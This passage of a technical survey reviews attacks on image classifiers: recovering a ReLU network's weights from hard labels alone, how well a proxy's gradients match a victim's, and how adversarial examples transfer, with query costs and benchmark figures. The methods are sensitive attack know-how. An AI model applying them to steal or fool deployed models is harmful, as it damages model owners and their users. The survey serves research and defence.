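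*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lowd and Meek with the first adversarial reverse-engineering attack, in 2005. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematical question back further, to 1991, when Baum proved that an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees only their labels can efficiently learn networks of up to four neurons. But Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that if someone else chooses the inputs, even deciding whether any three-neuron network fits the labels is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method always works.

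### What labels cannot settle

The classifier $30x_1 + 40x_2 > 50$ gives the same label as the original one for every input. Its scores are different. At (2, 0) the first classifier is 73.1% sure of "yes" and the second is 99.995% sure, and no number of labels will tell the attacker which of the two is answering. Ito and colleagues state the general rule: multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same function to all of them, leaves every label unchanged. (Confidence scores don't reveal an added function either, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. They do reveal the multiplier.)

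An unknown multiplier does little harm to an attacker who wants adversarial examples, since (3, 4) and (30, 40) point the same way. The gradient away from the boundary is a bigger problem. Take the original logit and multiply it by $e^{-x_1}$:

$$z' = e^{-x_1}(3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5)$$

The new factor is always positive, so it changes neither the sign of the logit nor any label. On the boundary the bracket is zero, so the gradient still points along (3, 4). At (2, 1), where the bracket equals 5, the gradient points along (−2, 4), and its first component has changed sign.

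Suppose an attacker at (2, 1) wants to turn "yes" into "no" and may change each input by up to 0.5. Following the original gradient lowers both inputs and reduces the bracket from 5 to 1.5. Following the new gradient raises the first input and lowers the second, which reduces the bracket only to 4.5. The two classifiers give identical labels, but the original gradient is a much better guide to the boundary.

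Labels determine where the boundary lies and which way the gradient points on it, but not the gradient elsewhere. A proxy has a gradient everywhere because training fits a fairly smooth function to the labels. That smoothness comes from the proxy's architecture and training, so the attacker has to assume that the victim is smooth in a similar way.

The assumption can fail without hurting the attacker, who only needs the victim's gradient as a means of finding an input on the other side of the boundary. In the example, which is a simple case of gradient masking, an attacker who has the altered classifier's weights and follows its true gradient does worse than one who fits a straight line to its labels.

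### How a network's weights show up in its labels

An attacker who knows more about the victim's form can recover more than its boundary. Most of the mathematical work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on if it is positive. Otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. Cryptographers took up the problem because these networks resemble block ciphers. Both alternate linear steps containing secret numbers with fixed nonlinear steps, and in both cases the attacker chooses inputs to find the secret numbers.

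The inputs at which a neuron switches form a surface, and the surfaces of all the neurons together divide the input space into regions. Inside a region no neuron switches, so the network is linear and any decision boundary there is flat. The boundary bends where it crosses one of these surfaces into the next region.

An attacker who sees the raw logits can move in a straight line and notice the slope change at every switching surface. One who sees only labels will pass through most of these surfaces without noticing anything. Carlini and colleagues realised that the bends in the decision boundary are the exception, because there a hidden neuron affects the labels. (They call these places dual points, and Ito and colleagues call them intersection points.)

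To find a bend, the attacker takes two random inputs with different labels and searches between them for a point on the boundary. The attacker then finds a second boundary point nearby and follows the straight line through both points until it leaves the boundary, which means that the line has passed a bend. The attacker then uses the procedure with the distances $\beta_i$ to measure the tilt of the boundary on each side of the bend.

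With two inputs, switching surfaces in the first layer are straight lines, and each bend in the decision boundary is a single point on one of them. Suppose the attacker finds two bends caused by the same neuron, at (4, 0) and (2, 1). The neuron's switching line passes through both, so its equation is $x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$ and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. With three inputs, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet along straight edges. Each edge lies in the switching plane of the neuron that caused it. The plane could still rotate around a single edge, so the attacker needs a second edge to determine it. The attacker can also test whether two edges belong to the same neuron by checking whether they lie in a common plane, since two unrelated lines in space almost never do.

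The need for a second bend comes directly from the hidden scores. Let $\mathbf{m}_{\text{on}}$ and $\mathbf{m}_{\text{off}}$ be the gradients of the gap between the top two logits on the neuron's active and inactive sides. They differ only by the neuron's own contribution:

$$\mathbf{m}_{\text{on}} = \mathbf{m}_{\text{off}} + \beta\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's weight vector, expressed in input coordinates, and $\beta$ is an unknown scalar. An attacker with exact logits can measure both gradients and subtract one from the other to find the direction of $\mathbf{w}$ from a single bend. An attacker with only labels can find the directions of the two gradients but not their lengths, and so learns only that $\mathbf{w}$ lies in the plane they span. A second bend gives a second plane, and $\mathbf{w}$ lies where the two planes intersect.

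### Finding the signs and moving to the next layer

The line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$ could come from a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2 - 4)$ or from one that computes $\max(0, 4 - x_1 - 2x_2)$. The attacker knows where the neuron switches but not on which side it is active. For a layer of 256 neurons, trying every possibility means testing $2^{256}$ combinations.

Carlini and colleagues determine which side of a bend is the target neuron's active side by moving along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. On the active side, the target neuron's output changes as the attacker moves, which makes the later neurons change faster and usually brings the next switch sooner. A rough calculation suggests that they change $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as fast on the active side, and in a test on a real network the ratio was about 1.2. For an average neuron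 in the second layer, the later neurons changed faster on the active side at 96% of bends. In the third layer the figure was 82%, and for the hardest neuron there it was 59%. Because a single comparison can be wrong, the attacker repeats it at many bends and takes a majority vote. If each comparison is correct only 55% of the time, about 1,000 bends give 99% confidence.

Once the attacker has the weights, biases and signs of the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input. The second layer's switching surfaces bend in input space wherever a first-layer neuron switches, but they are flat in the space of first-layer outputs, so the attacker can repeat the procedure on the second layer.

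The repetition gets harder with depth because the attacker can't choose the first layer's outputs freely, and many of them are zero at any given bend. The attacker can't learn a weight from a bend where its input is zero, so they have to collect bends until every neuron in the previous layer has been active at least once. Carlini and colleagues needed a few thousand bends for the early layers of their network, but later layers could require millions.

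The finished copy may list a layer's neurons in a different order or scale each neuron's weights differently without changing any label, because the next layer can compensate.

### From exponential time to polynomial time

Results for attackers who see raw outputs came first each time, but the delay has shortened. These are the dates of the conferences or papers:

| Result | Raw outputs | Labels only |
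|---|---|---|
| First attack on networks with several hidden layers, with exponential time for the signs | August 2020 | December 2024 |
| Polynomial time | May 2024 | May 2025 |
| Complete extraction of trained deep networks, without inside information | May 2026 | September 2026 |

An attack takes exponential time if each additional neuron multiplies the work by some factor, and polynomial time if the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. Yi Chen and others presented the first label-only attack at Asiacrypt in 2024. It needed a polynomial number of queries but had to guess the signs. According to Carlini and colleagues, it handled only two-class classifiers, and the largest network in its tests had four hidden neurons.

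Carlini and colleagues presented a method at Eurocrypt 2025 that removed the guessing. They tested it on a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They recovered most neurons' weights to at least 18 bits, and every sign correctly. Finding the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and the signs about 8.5 hours.

This experiment tested the method's parts and relied heavily on access to the victim network's internals. The researchers computed the tilt of the boundary from the network's own weights instead of searching for it with queries. When they attacked one layer, they assumed perfect recovery of all the earlier ones. They also left out the time needed to identify which bends belonged to the same neuron, because comparing a million bends in pairs would have taken weeks. The experiment supports the claim that the boundary's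 shape contains the weights, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have extracted them.

Chen and colleagues attacked the problem of sorting the bends in August 2026. Let $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$ be the directions of the boundary's gradient on the two sides of a bend, each scaled to length one. They compute

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{n}_1 - (\mathbf{n}_1 \cdot \mathbf{n}_2)\,\mathbf{n}_2$$

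which removes from the first direction everything it shares with the second. What remains is mostly the contribution of the neuron that switched. In a wide layer, $\mathbf{v}$ is nearly parallel to that neuron's weights, so two bends belong together if their vectors are nearly parallel to each other. Sorting 2,000 bends this way took about a minute, against an estimated 847 hours with the earlier test. In narrow layers the approximation is worse, and the researchers switch to a slower test that checks whether the planes from two bends meet in a line.

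### Neurons that never switch

The attack can find a neuron only if the neuron switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that some neurons in deep networks practically never do. They trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and recorded how often each neuron was active. Among the neurons that switched least in each layer, the switching rate fell roughly exponentially with depth. The number of bends a search found for each neuron was proportional to how often the neuron switched. Finding every neuron may therefore take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth.

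Neurons that are always inactive don't hinder the attack, because they contribute nothing to the output. A neuron that is always active contributes to every output, but the attacker never sees the bend that would reveal it. Ito and colleagues removed one such neuron from the ninth layer of their networks and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error in the recovered weights at first, but then the error levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the victim's width.

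They also propose a remedy, which is to recover an always-active neuron's weights in combination with those of the neurons it feeds into. The weights combine because an always-active neuron never has its output set to zero, so it acts as a linear step. The bends of the later neurons reveal the combined weights. If a layer has several always-active neurons, the attacker can't separate them but can recover enough to reproduce their joint effect. In tests on layers with 1, 2 and 13 always-active neurons, the recovered combinations matched the true ones almost perfectly.

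The repaired copy agrees with the victim as long as none of these neurons changes state. If there are $n$ always-active and $m$ always-inactive neurons, and each changes state on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the two models agree on at least a share $1-(n+m)\varepsilon$ of inputs. This bound applies to random inputs, not to adversarial examples, and someone who searches for unusual inputs might find one that switches such a neuron.

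Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the one by Carlini and colleagues "entirely theoretical" because both assume the attacker can measure the bends without error.

### Extraction without help from inside

Two papers from the following months describe attacks that used only labels throughout. Chen and colleagues extracted the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. Because neurons in a convolutional layer share weights, the researchers could pool the bends caused by different neurons.

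The attack recovered roughly 2,600 parameters in 12.65 hours, using $2^{30.96}$ queries (about 2.1 billion). An earlier attack on the same layers, with access to raw outputs, needed $2^{27.29}$ queries (about 164 million). The label attack used about 13 times as many queries, but this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the outputs, because the two attacks work differently. The label attack was also more accurate and faster than the earlier one, which took 42 hours.

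In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first extraction of complete, trained deep networks from labels alone. They trained four networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Their main advance is finding the signs without further queries. At each bend, the boundary's gradient includes the neuron's own weights only on the active side. Averaged over many bends, the weights therefore line up more strongly with the gradient on that side, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one.

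On a wider network, the new method found 506 of 510 signs, while the older method, which walks along the boundary, found 337. Both used the same 50 bends per neuron, measured without error. The older method normally uses hundreds of bends or more, so 50 put it at a disadvantage.

In the real attack, measurement errors sometimes made bends from different neurons in the deeper layers pass the test for belonging to the same neuron, which produced neurons that didn't exist. The researchers removed these by checking whether the decision boundary bent where each supposed neuron should switch. They also searched for more bends to fill in missing weights. Where no suitable bend existed, they used their method for always-active neurons.

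The attack recovered all but at most three neurons in each network, and those it missed were each active on at most 1% of test inputs. The copies gave the same label as the victim networks on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Agreement on noise can be easy to achieve, so the weights are better evidence. In every hidden layer, each recovered neuron's weights were within $10^{-5}$ of the true ones, after scaling both to length one. The few missed neurons could matter more for real pictures than for noise.

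All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) removed this assumption for convolutional networks. A neuron in a convolutional layer is connected to only a small patch of the layer's input, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The size of the non-zero patch reveals the size of the filter, and the distance between the patches of neighbouring neurons reveals how far the filter moves at each step. Similar patterns reveal the number of filters and how the network combines neighbouring outputs. The method recovered the architecture of every network tested with only a few additional queries, and worked equally well with labels and raw outputs. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can already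 recover the weights.

### How much the attackers needed

The table lists the main label-only experiments, with the information that the researchers took from inside the victim.

| Victim | What they recovered | Label queries | Inside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 832 hidden neurons (2024) | All weights and signs, tested layer by layer | No total given | Boundary gradients, sorting of bends, perfect earlier layers |
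| The same network (August 2026) | Weights without signs for all of layer 1 and 238 of 256 neurons in layer 2 | 7.2 million | Gradients used to find bends |
| Digit network, 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 (August 2026) | Weights without signs for layers 1 and 2 and 26 neurons in layer 3 | 4.9 billion for layer 3 | None |
| LeNet-5 (August 2026) | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | None |
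| Digit and clothing networks, four hidden layers of 16 (September 2026) | Complete network | 5.3 billion | None |
| Digit and clothing networks, six hidden layers of 16 (September 2026) | All but one to three neurons | 106 billion | None |

The attack in the second row took only 7.2 million queries, about 72 per bend, because the attacker was given the gradients. Without them, the September attacks took about 265,000 queries per bend. The attacker has to measure the boundary's tilt on both sides of every bend, and each measurement requires a separate high-precision search for each of the 784 pixels.

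The number of queries needed per bend thus grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. If the number of queries grew in proportion, a single bend would take about 50 million. A classifier of such photographs would also have far more neurons to find.

At the 2018 prices of $1 to $10 per thousand queries, extracting one of the networks with four hidden layers would cost between $5 million and $53 million, and extracting one with six would cost between $106 million and $1.1 billion. These networks have about 14,000 parameters, and anyone could train one from scratch on public data in minutes. The proxy attack on MetaMind, which did not aim for an exact copy, used 6,400 labels.

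### Conditions that a real service may not meet

The extraction attacks require arbitrary real numbers as inputs. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 values per colour channel, so a binary search along one pixel ends after eight steps, with an error of up to 1/255 of the range. This is accurate enough to find the sign of a large weight in a linear classifier, but far too coarse for measuring bends in a deep network, where small errors in one layer spoil the recovery of the next. The attacks also use inputs that no image file can hold, such as negative pixel values. Jagielski and colleagues' proof that some small networks are impractical to copy likewise depends on 8-bit pixels. Both obstacles come from the input format, not from hiding the scores.

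The attack also requires high-precision arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues ran their networks with 64-bit numbers, but operators often run classifiers at 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory. Rounding makes the victim classifier's boundary slightly jagged at small scales, and the attacker could mistake the steps for bends.

The victims were also small or simple. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 52% of test images correctly, when the best classifiers reached 99.5%. Its layers were all fully connected, meaning that every neuron took input from every neuron in the previous layer. The attack also requires a network made of exactly linear pieces. Modern image classifiers often contain components that don't meet this requirement, so these label-only results don't cover those classifiers.

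A proxy attacker needs none of these conditions, but gets no guarantee about the result.

The comparisons with raw outputs need care too, because few services return raw outputs. Carlini and colleagues distinguish five kinds of answer: the top label, the top label with its score, the top few labels with scores, all the scores, and the logits themselves. The cryptographic papers compare top labels with logits, and their raw-output attacks rely on 64-bit logits. A service that gives its scores to two decimal places already withholds most of that information. Removing the scores altogether is then a smaller change than the one these papers measure, so the factor of 13 for LeNet-5 is weak evidence of how much protection it would add.

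## Measurements of how well a proxy's gradients match the victim's

Training a proxy on labels doesn't guarantee that its gradient resembles the victim's. Experiments comparing the two have found that they often match only weakly, but that this can be enough for an attack to succeed.

Most of these studies test only part of the attack, because they use an independent proxy, which is a model trained on a dataset for the same task without any of the victim's outputs. They measure what an attacker can do without querying the victim, and hiding confidence scores has no effect on such an attacker. Testing the full attack requires a proxy trained on the victim's labels.

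### Cosine, signs and transfer

Write $g$ for the victim's input gradient and $\hat g$ for the proxy's. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \hat g}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \hat g \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Sign agreement is the share of pixels for which both gradients have the same sign, and two unrelated gradients agree on about half. The transfer rate measures the result of the attack directly, but it also depends on how much the attacker changes the image and on the victim's confidence on the original image.

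Two proxies can have similar cosines with the victim's gradient but differ in sign agreement. Of the two imperfect proxies for the four-pixel victim described earlier, one matches every sign and has a cosine of 0.80. The other has a wrong sign and a cosine of 0.71, which is only slightly lower, but an attack using it needs a larger step to succeed.

### Why a weak match can be enough

For a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss rises by roughly the change in each pixel times the victim's slope for that pixel, summed over all pixels:

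$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g$$

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this expansion to compare an attacker who has the victim's gradient with one who has only a proxy's. Suppose the attacker may make any change of total length $\varepsilon$. The proxy's gradient suggests a step of that length along $\hat g$, which raises the victim's loss by

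$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

The cosine between the proxy's gradient and the victim's is the fraction of the white-box attack's effect that the attacker achieves with the proxy, because using the victim's own gradient would give a cosine of 1.

The fast gradient sign method limits the change to each pixel instead, and the expansion then gives

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \Big( \sum_{\text{signs match}} |g_i| \; - \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i| \Big)$$

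A wrong sign costs the attacker a lot if the victim is sensitive to that pixel, and almost nothing if the victim ignores it.

Suppose a linear victim with two classes reads colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs. Each of its weights is 0.02 or −0.02, and its airplane logit for one photograph is 6.9, which means 99.9% confidence. The proxy's weights are also all the same size, and their signs match the victim's on 55% of inputs. The cosine between the two models' gradients is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

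| Direction of the change | Signs that match | Shift in the logit at 8/255 per input | Change per input needed to overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own gradient | 100% | 94.4 | 0.6/255 |
| Proxy with a cosine of 0.1 | 55% | 9.4 | 5.8/255 |
| Random signs | About 50% | About 0.2 | About 227/255 |

The proxy gets 45% of the signs wrong, but the attacker still needs a change of only about 6/255. Random signs do far worse because their cosine with the victim's gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs, or 0.0026 here. A cosine of 0.1 is 39 times as large. With four inputs, the typical random cosine would be 0.5, so a cosine of 0.1 would be no better than chance.

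In a real network, the gradient changes as the image moves, so an attacker may lose much of this advantage over a longer step.

### Gradient signs on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues compared gradient signs in an appendix to their 2016 paper. They used the nine proxies of different architectures that they had trained on the labels of a local digit classifier, so the comparison covers the full attack. For each pixel, they counted how often the gradient was positive in the proxy (a share $p$ of images), in the victim ($q$) and in both at once ($r$). If the signs were independent, $r$ would be close to $pq$. They added up the departures from this over all 784 pixels, for $N$ images:

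$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \frac{N\,(r - pq)^2}{pq}$$

A pair of random sign patterns scored 596. The nine proxies scored between 61,403 and 88,813, which chance could not plausibly produce.

The score shows that the signs are related, but not how closely, because it grows with the number of images, $N$. If $N$ was 10,000, the size of MNIST's test set, and both signs were equally common, the lowest score would mean that the signs agreed on roughly 59% of images at a typical pixel. The score was also a poor guide to transfer. The proxy with the lowest score had the best transfer rate, 75.74%, while the one with the highest score had a rate of 61.17%.

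Maps of the agreement at each pixel were more informative. The signs agreed more often in the centre of the image, where the digit is, and this pattern grew stronger as the attacker added rounds of training. For each digit, the signs agreed on the pixels that matter for recognising it. Proxies with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels on which the signs frequently agreed. The expansion predicts this, since wrong signs at the edges do little harm to the attack if the victim hardly uses those pixels.

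### Three quantities that predict transfer

Demontis and colleagues identified three quantities that affect whether an attack transfers. Two of them come straight from the expansion: the size of the victim's gradient, $\lVert g \rVert$, and its alignment with the proxy's gradient, $\cos\theta$. The third is the variability of the proxy's loss, defined as the variance of the loss at a given image when the attacker retrains the proxy on different samples of data:

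$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L\big]^2$$

If $V$ is large, the proxy's loss has peaks that depend on which training images the attacker collected. An attack that climbs one of these peaks fools the proxy, but the victim's loss probably has no peak in the same place.

They tested this with proxies trained independently of the victims. The victims learned to tell 8s from 9s using 5,900 MNIST images, and the proxies learned the same task from another 5,900 with the dataset's own labels. They trained six types of classifier, each in two versions, one more strongly regularised than the other. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, usually by penalising large weights, and makes its output smoother.

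Among victims of the same type, those made smoother by stronger regularisation had smaller gradients and were harder to fool, even for an attacker with full access. This did not hold across types, as one of the logistic regressions had the largest gradients of all the victims but was not the easiest to fool. Smoother proxies produced adversarial examples that transferred better on average, and these proxies did about as well when the attacker had only a fifth of the data. Attacks kept more of their white-box effect when the proxy's gradient was better aligned with the victim's.

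Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient to compare with a proxy's, but small input changes computed on other models often fooled them. One tree, for example, tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The researchers then repeated the experiment on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. The main findings held, except that random forests were much harder to fool, because changing a few features rarely affects every tree.

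These are correlations, so something else could explain both alignment and transfer. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, controlled the alignment directly by training 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, eight with parallel gradients and eight with perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. They trained both networks in each pair themselves, so neither had to learn from the other's labels.

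Adam and colleagues also switched noise-removing components on or off at three points inside a network that classifies digits. Adversarial examples made with all three switched on fooled the other versions 78% to 96% of the time where the cosine was between 0.65 and 0.77, but less than 1% of the time where it was between 0.19 and 0.25.

This collapse is consistent with the calculation that used a cosine of 0.1, because the attack in this test looked for the smallest change that fools the first model. Such an example barely crosses that model's boundary, so it has no extra margin to make up for a weak match. An attacker who expects a weak match should use the largest permitted change, as Demontis and colleagues did.

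A developer can also misalign a model's gradients on purpose. In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020), adversarial examples from several ordinary networks fooled a victim with misaligned gradients less often than they fooled a normal one. Those networks weren't trained on the victim's labels, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against a proxy that was.

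### Accuracy, fidelity and matching gradients

A proxy can mislabel many images and still have the right gradient. For example, suppose a proxy has the same weights as the four-pixel victim, but its airplane logit is 2 lower on every image. The example image then has a logit of −0.4 instead of 1.6, so the proxy classifies it as a cat. The proxy makes the same mistake on every image whose logit under the victim is between 0 and 2, but the gradient of its logit is still identical to the victim's.

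Something similar may explain why the traffic-sign proxy with 60.12% accuracy did as well as the more accurate ones. Papernot and colleagues reported gradient signs only for digits, so nobody can check this explanation against their data.

Across the nine proxies for the digit classifier, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is 0.88. It is this high mostly because the proxy with the victim's own architecture had the highest accuracy and transfer rate, while the three without convolutional layers had the lowest of both. Among the other five, the correlation is −0.26. Low accuracy can therefore indicate an unsuitable architecture, but small differences in accuracy between reasonable proxies are a poor guide to transfer.

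High fidelity doesn't guarantee a matching gradient either. Suppose the images have a fifth pixel that is black in every ordinary image, like the corners of an MNIST digit. The victim gives this pixel a weight of 4. The proxy gives it −4 but copies the other four weights exactly. A black pixel has the value 0, so the two models give the same label to every ordinary image. Fidelity is therefore 100%, but the cosine between the models' gradients is only 0.06.

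The attacker now takes a step of 0.25 using the proxy. The first four pixels lower the victim's logit by 2, as before, but the fifth raises it by 1. The logit ends at 0.6, so the victim still classifies the image as "airplane". Confidence scores for ordinary images would not have revealed the problem, because the proxy matches those too. To find it, the attacker would have to query an image in which the fifth pixel is not black.

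Large networks can also agree on labels while their gradients differ. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 100 images that all five classified correctly, so any two networks had perfect fidelity on them. The networks' gradients were still almost perpendicular.

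Adversarial examples still transferred between these networks. After the researchers altered the images using one network, the others classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. The changes were large, typically about 23 of the 255 brightness levels. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' decision boundaries lay in similar places, which they offer as a partial explanation. Another possible explanation, based on the calculation with 150,528 inputs, is that gradients that are almost perpendicular can still be far better aligned than chance.

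Fidelity and transfer can also improve together. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first had proxies learn general visual features from unlabelled images, then trained them on the victim's answers. With 1,000 queries to a classifier of small photographs, their proxy reached 71.75% fidelity, compared with 35.38% for a proxy that queried random images from the same collection. They report that their adversarial examples transferred better than those of earlier extraction attacks, by a margin of up to 26%. The method changed both the proxy's features and the choice of queries, so the higher fidelity did not necessarily cause the better transfer.

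### What makes a better proxy

Most research on improving transfer uses independent proxies. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared more than 30 methods on ImageNet, with changes of up to 8/255. One basic attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. When it used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the proxy, the victims still classified 87.79% of the altered images correctly.

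That figure was 86.16% without the resizing and cropping that most classifiers apply to their inputs, so tests that omit these steps slightly overstate the danger. The best combination of refinements reduced the victims' accuracy to 42.42%, averaged over ten choices of proxy. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, generally made better proxies than traditional convolutional networks.

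In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested over 100 attack methods, changing images by up to 16/255. The table shows how often four victims that use transformer components misclassified images altered with convolutional proxies. The rates include any images that the victims would have misclassified unaltered.

| Proxy and attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
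|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one step | 11.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50, ten steps | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50, ten steps with momentum | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Four convolutional networks together, ten steps with momentum | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one raised the success rate against the proxy itself from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered it against all four victims. The extra steps fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the victims didn't share. Momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, reduces this overfitting. In the digit experiments by Juuti and colleagues, by contrast, smaller steps more than doubled the transfer rate, but the proxies had learned from the victim's labels and the images were much simpler.

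Attacking an ensemble of proxies at once reduces it further, because the peculiarities of each partly cancel and the change to the image concentrates on weaknesses they share. OPS, the most successful method in the comparison, gets a similar effect from a single network by combining gradients from many transformed and slightly perturbed copies of the image.

An attacker can also imitate an ensemble by making random changes to one proxy's weights. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this with ResNet-50 in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, and found that also randomising the input raised the average success rate by a further 17.05%. Their method also trains the proxy to have a flat loss, meaning one that changes little when the weights or the input change slightly. In a doctoral thesis, Gubri trained proxies specifically to have a loss that is flat with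 respect to their weights, which raised success rates by up to 47 percentage points compared with stopping training early. Both results fit the finding by Demontis and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer better from proxies with a stable loss.

The evidence is mixed on whether robust proxies produce examples that transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples from adversarially trained ImageNet models reduced victims' accuracy more than examples from ordinary ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained victims. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers of small photographs by their robustness to white-box attack, and found no consistent relationship between a proxy's robustness and how well its examples transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on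 the attack.

One study compared defended proxies with undefended ones, while the other compared defended proxies with each other. Both results could be true if some robustness helps but additional robustness adds little.

High success rates in these comparisons call for some caution. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did worse than older ones that the newer methods' inventors had left out of their comparisons. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual test, with a single ResNet-50 as the proxy, can overestimate how well an attack transfers, because switching to another proxy under the same rules can also produce high success rates.

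### Targeted attacks

The rates so far are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the victim gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, which on ImageNet means raising one class's logit above those of the other 999. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made using a single network almost never transferred with the intended label. When they made the examples by attacking several networks at once, a large proportion did.

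Using an ensemble of proxies isn't enough to make targeted attacks transfer reliably to current models. In 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, a basic targeted attack computed on four convolutional networks together produced the chosen label at most 0.9% of the time on any of the four victims in the table. L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to apply at each step, used ResNet-50 as its only proxy and succeeded 41.5% of the time against ViT and 84.3% against Swin. Its untargeted success rates were 63.2% and 86.4%, so the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks has nearly closed for some pairs of models.

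The 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues assumes that the attacker has the victim's training data or a proxy trained on it. Someone attacking a private service often has neither and would have to rely on the labels the victim returns. The benchmark doesn't measure how well those labels could make up for the missing data.

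## Controlled comparisons of label-only and confidence-score access

To measure how much a victim's confidence scores help an attacker, researchers run the same attack twice, once with the scores and once with only the labels. Proxies trained only on labels nearly always perform worse. The gap ranges from a fraction of a percentage point on easy tasks to more than 35 points on harder ones, and an attacker can often close it by sending more queries.

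### What a score adds to a label

A proxy learns by lowering its cross-entropy. If the victim returns a score $q_i$ for each class and the proxy's own probabilities are $p_i$, the loss for one query, and its slope with respect to the proxy's logit $z_i$, are

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

Training moves each of the proxy's probabilities towards $q_i$, the victim's probability for the same class $i$, and stops changing them when they all match. A hard label is the special case in which $q_i$ is 1 for the named class and 0 for all others.

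The four-pixel victim from the first section gives its example image an airplane score of 83.2%. Suppose the proxy currently gives it 95%. Training on the score gives a slope of 0.95 − 0.832 = 0.118, which lowers the airplane logit. Training on the label gives a slope of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which raises the logit even though the proxy is already too confident. Labels indicate which side of the boundary an image is on, so how steeply the proxy's logits rise away from the boundary depends largely on when the attacker stops training.

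Scores used in this way are called soft targets and are common in knowledge distillation, which trains a small network on the outputs of a large one to get a model that takes less compute to run. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that an attacker can use any distillation method that needs only the large network's outputs and starts after that network has been trained.

Soft targets also rank the classes that the victim model did not predict. A photograph labelled "airplane" might score 15% for "bird" and 0.1% for "truck", which suggests that the boundary with "bird" is much closer. This helps an attacker who wants the model to output a particular wrong class. An attacker who sees only labels has to find that boundary by trial and error.

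When the victim model gives one class a probability close to 1, training the proxy on confidence scores is little different from training it on hard labels. A score of 99.99%, for example, differs from a hard label by only 0.0001. An attacker who solves equations for the victim's weights can still use the score's last digits if the service returns them.

### Small models: solving equations or searching for the boundary

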